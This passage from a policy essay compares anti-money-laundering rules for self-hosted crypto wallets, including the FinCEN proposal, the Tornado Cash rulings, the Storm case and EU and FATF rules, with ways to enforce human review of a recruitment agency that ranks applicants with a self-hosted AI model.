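Insurers could do more for human oversight by asking about it before they sell a policy, as they already do with computer security. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, the electronics manufacturer International Control Services, had wrongly stated that it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. An agency that falsely declared that a recruiter reads every CV would also risk losing its policy.

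The insurer would check the declaration most carefully after a claim, when it has a reason to avoid paying. Cancelling the policy would punish the agency but could leave the rejected applicants with a judgment against a firm with €200,000 in assets. Compulsory motor insurance in the EU largely avoids this by making the insurer pay the victim and then recover the money from the driver. A compulsory policy for firms that rank job applicants would need the same rule.

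## Rules for self-hosted crypto wallets

Financial regulators have already had to decide what to do when software removes the company their rules relied on. Anti-money-laundering law requires banks and other institutions that hold customers' money to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. Cryptocurrency software then let people hold and send money without an institution, much as open-weight models let the recruitment agency rank applicants without a hosting company.

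A self-hosted wallet, which regulators often call "unhosted", is software or a device that keeps the secret key to someone's cryptocurrency under that person's sole control. A smart contract is a program that runs automatically when someone sends it a transaction. It is stored on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. Anyone can use a self-hosted wallet or a smart contract without permission.

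### The American proposal of 2020

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) made the first serious attempt to cover self-hosted wallets in December 2020. Its proposed rule, *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* (2020), would have applied to banks and money services businesses, including crypto exchanges. These firms would have had to report transactions above $10,000 and keep records of those above $3,000, according to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel's *FinCEN Releases Notice of Proposed Rulemaking and FAQs* (2020). They would also have had to verify the identity of customers who dealt with self-hosted wallets above these thresholds.

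The proposal placed no requirements on the wallets themselves. If a customer withdrew $12,000 from an exchange to their own wallet, the exchange would have had to report it. If the customer then sent the money to a friend's wallet, nobody would have had to report that transfer.

The industry objected mainly that exchanges would have had to collect information about the other party to a transaction. Wallet software does not collect its user's name, and a smart contract has no name or physical address. Ostroff (2024) reports that critics called the rule unfeasible. FinCEN reopened the comment period but never finalized the rule. CryptoSlate (2026) dates the rule's withdrawal to 12 April 2024, the date in the Treasury's list of completed actions, while Ostroff gives 19 August.

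### Tornado Cash and the ruling on ownerless software

Anyone who knows a wallet's address can follow its payments on a public blockchain. Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, hides the link between the wallet that sends money and the one that receives it. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, and keeps a secret code. Later the user withdraws the same amount to a new wallet, using a cryptographic proof that the code matches one of the deposits without revealing which one. If the pool holds 500 deposits and there are no other clues, an observer has a 1 in 500 chance of guessing the right one. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up their power to change the main contracts.

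In August 2022 the Treasury's sanctions office banned Americans from any dealings with Tornado Cash, which it accused of laundering money for North Korean hackers and others. The sanctions list included Tornado Cash's website and a number of wallet addresses, according to Morgan Lewis (2024). The ban had some effect on companies. GitHub took down the code, and the issuer of USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar, froze the USDC at the listed addresses, but Tornado Cash's contracts kept running.

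Six users sued and lost in the district court, but won on appeal in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* on 26 November 2024. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block property, and the Fifth Circuit held that contracts nobody can change are not property, because nobody can own them or exclude others from using them (Greenberg Traurig, 2024). The law firm BCLP notes that this reasoning probably does not help the many networks whose organisers keep some control.

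The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. A month later, federal judge Robert Pitman barred the Treasury from putting it back.

Published model weights resemble the Tornado Cash smart contracts in that the publisher can't recall them. The agency's ranking tool, however, runs only when an employee starts it, and the agency can change it, switch it off and keep everyone else from using it. In *Van Loon*, the Fifth Circuit found that no one had this kind of control over the contracts, so the case gives the agency no defence.

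### The case against Roman Storm

Prosecutors also pursued the people who built the sanctioned software. In August 2023 they charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's developers, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. His lawyers argued that he never held or controlled users' money. Prosecutors pointed to the business around the smart contracts, including the website most people used to access them.

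In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction, and in March 2026 prosecutors sought a second trial on the undecided charges. All three charges were still unresolved when the judge heard arguments in April.

Prosecutors have an easier task when a service has an operator. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, an older kind of mixing service, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld his conviction in 2026. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

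Giving up control only on paper does not work well either. The founders of a trading platform transferred it to Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who vote on changes, and advertised the move as a way to avoid enforcement. They kept enough tokens to stay in charge. In 2023 a federal court ordered Ooki DAO to pay more than $643,000, but the ruling is a weak precedent because nobody appeared to defend the DAO. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, uses the case as an example in its latest report, *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026).

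A small firm that hosts a model is much closer to Sterlingov's position than to Storm's. An agency that uses its model to rank applicants is doing the ranking itself, so nobody has to decide whether writing general software makes it responsible for what strangers do with that software.

### Duties where private wallets meet exchanges

Most authorities regulate the exchange when it deals with a self-hosted wallet. FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) explains that its standards generally place obligations on intermediaries rather than individuals. An exchange should collect the names of the sender and recipient even when one of them uses a self-hosted wallet. The rules do not cover transfers between two self-hosted wallets.

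The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1113* (2023) takes the same approach. It covers a transfer only if at least one crypto-asset service provider, such as an exchange, acts for the sender or the recipient. The provider must record who is sending and receiving. For transfers above €1,000, it must also check whether its client owns or controls the self-hosted wallet, according to a European Parliament summary. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on these rules have applied since 30 December 2024.

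The exchange can easily check that a client owns a wallet by asking the client to sign a message with the wallet's secret key or to send a tiny agreed amount from the wallet. Only someone with the key can do either, and software verifies the result. The exchange does not have to inspect the client's computer, so Sokhansanj's objection to monitoring private machines hardly applies.

The check proves control of a wallet on one occasion but does not show where the money went before or afterwards. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority must issue further guidelines by 10 July 2027, including on how to identify the person behind a self-hosted address.

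Some countries go further. Singapore expects exchanges to consider allowing transfers only between a customer's account and the customer's own wallet. Germany licensed an issuer of euro tokens on the condition that it verify the owner of a self-hosted wallet before redeeming tokens to that wallet, trace the tokens' history, and limit how much each client could transfer.

FATF's report on decentralised finance, meaning financial services that run on smart contracts, applies similar thinking to software that nobody controls. FATF says regulators should license any person or company that controls a service, however the service is marketed. If nobody controls it, FATF accepts that regulators can't impose duties on the service directly. They should instead work through the regulated firms around it, including exchanges, the companies that run its website and the issuers of dollar tokens, who can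 often freeze tokens in a private wallet.

People who expect a freeze look for ways to avoid it. After one issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial group, the group launched its own dollar token and marketed it as impossible to freeze.

Enforcement against the exchanges themselves has been slow. In a survey published in July, FATF (2026) found that 91 of 109 jurisdictions had passed laws requiring exchanges to collect and pass on the names of senders and recipients, but 55 of those 91 had taken no supervisory or enforcement action under those laws. Decentralised services have had even less attention. Only two of 142 jurisdictions had licensed or registered one.

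### How much activity stays outside

Nobody has a reliable figure for transfers between private wallets. FATF tried to measure them with data from several companies, but their numbers differed too much for it to publish a definitive estimate. Only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect and assess such data.

Still, 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated these transfers called them high-risk. Only 31 collect the data, so at least 27 of the 58 apparently rated the risk without measuring how common the transfers are. Criminal cases give governments good reason to worry, but can't show how many ordinary people pay each other this way.

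The analytics company Chainalysis estimates illicit crypto transactions at $154 billion in 2025, 84% of them in stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency). That estimate does not measure the unregulated part of the market, because some of the total passed through exchanges and most private transfers may well be lawful.

The number of small firms that let a self-hosted model make decisions about people is just as uncertain, and there is no public ledger to estimate it from.

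### Who could ask the agency for proof

FATF has also begun to consider self-hosted AI models. In its July update, it warns that criminals can run open-weight models on their own graphics cards to avoid commercial platforms' safeguards and automate fraud. It recommends closer supervision of exchanges, token issuers and decentralised finance, but does not propose controls on the models.

The equivalent for human oversight would be a duty on the institutions that receive a model's output. The table lists the institutions that could have this duty in the agency's case.

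| Institution | What reaches it | What it could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Court | The agency's records, once somebody sues | Logs, notes and the recruiter's testimony |
| Insurer | Answers on an application form, and later any claims | A declaration that people review the rankings, then proof after a claim |
| Bank | Payments from clients and to staff | Documents that its staff could not judge |
| Large client | A shortlist for each vacancy | The reviewer's name and reasons, and a sample of the rejected CVs |

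The large client most closely resembles an exchange because it receives the model's output regularly and before anyone has sued. It also has some reason to ask, because in both Germany and the United States it may be liable for discrimination in the selection.

Suppose one client brings in 5% of the agency's €3 million turnover, or €150,000 a year, and a fifth of that, €30,000, is profit. If the client's vacancies also attract 5% of the applicants, reading their CVs costs about €1,200 a year (5% of €24,000). The agency would rather read them than lose the client. A fine under the AI Act or the GDPR is unlikely to give it as strong an incentive.

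The client could check a random sample, as a licensing inspector might. It could ask for five rejected CVs a month, each with the recruiter's reason, and read them in ten minutes. If 5% of the people rejected for its vacancies were clearly suitable, there would be a 95% chance that the 60 CVs it read in a year included at least one of them.

Most clients won't do this voluntarily, because they pay the agency to read CVs for them. A law could require employers above a certain size to ask recruiters whether software ranked the applicants and who reviewed the result. Public bodies could write the same questions into their contracts without a new law.

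Such a threshold would leave the same kind of gap as the EU's €1,000 limit. The agency could read the CVs for its large clients and leave the other 95% to the model. Launderers already look for brokers that ask no questions, and an agency that wanted to avoid review could work mainly for small employers. Agencies that didn't know about the rules would still learn about them from a client's questionnaire, as they would from a licence renewal form.

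### Where the comparison fails

Investigators of crypto crime start with a public record that nobody can delete. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole nearly $1.46 billion and moved it through more than 125,000 Ethereum wallets. Splitting the money made it much harder to follow, but every transfer is still on the ledger. Investigators can set an alert on a wallet and wait, for years if necessary, until the money moves. By contrast, the agency's ranking exists only on its own workstation, and the agency can delete the file the next day unless a law requires it to keep it.

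Criminals also usually want ordinary money eventually, so many of them go to an exchange or a broker. There are few large exchanges, and FATF (2026) estimates that the top 20 decentralised services account for more than 70% of activity in that market. Regulators can therefore start with a short list. The recruitment agency's clients, by contrast, are local employers, and each sees only the work done for its own vacancies.

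The result of the EU's ownership check is also definite, because a signature either matches the wallet or doesn't. No signature can prove that a recruiter weighed an applicant's experience before agreeing with the model. The client would receive a name, a time and a few lines of reasons. A language model on the same workstation could write these for all 1,950 rejected applicants overnight. The client would have to question the recruiter about particular applicants to find out whether the reasons were real.

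The most important difference is that an exchange handles the same coins that passed through the private wallets, so a check there can stop suspicious money. The agency's client receives only the 50 people the model favoured. The other 1,950 applicants each get their outcome by letter, and no institution sees those outcomes unless a rule requires the agency to disclose them.
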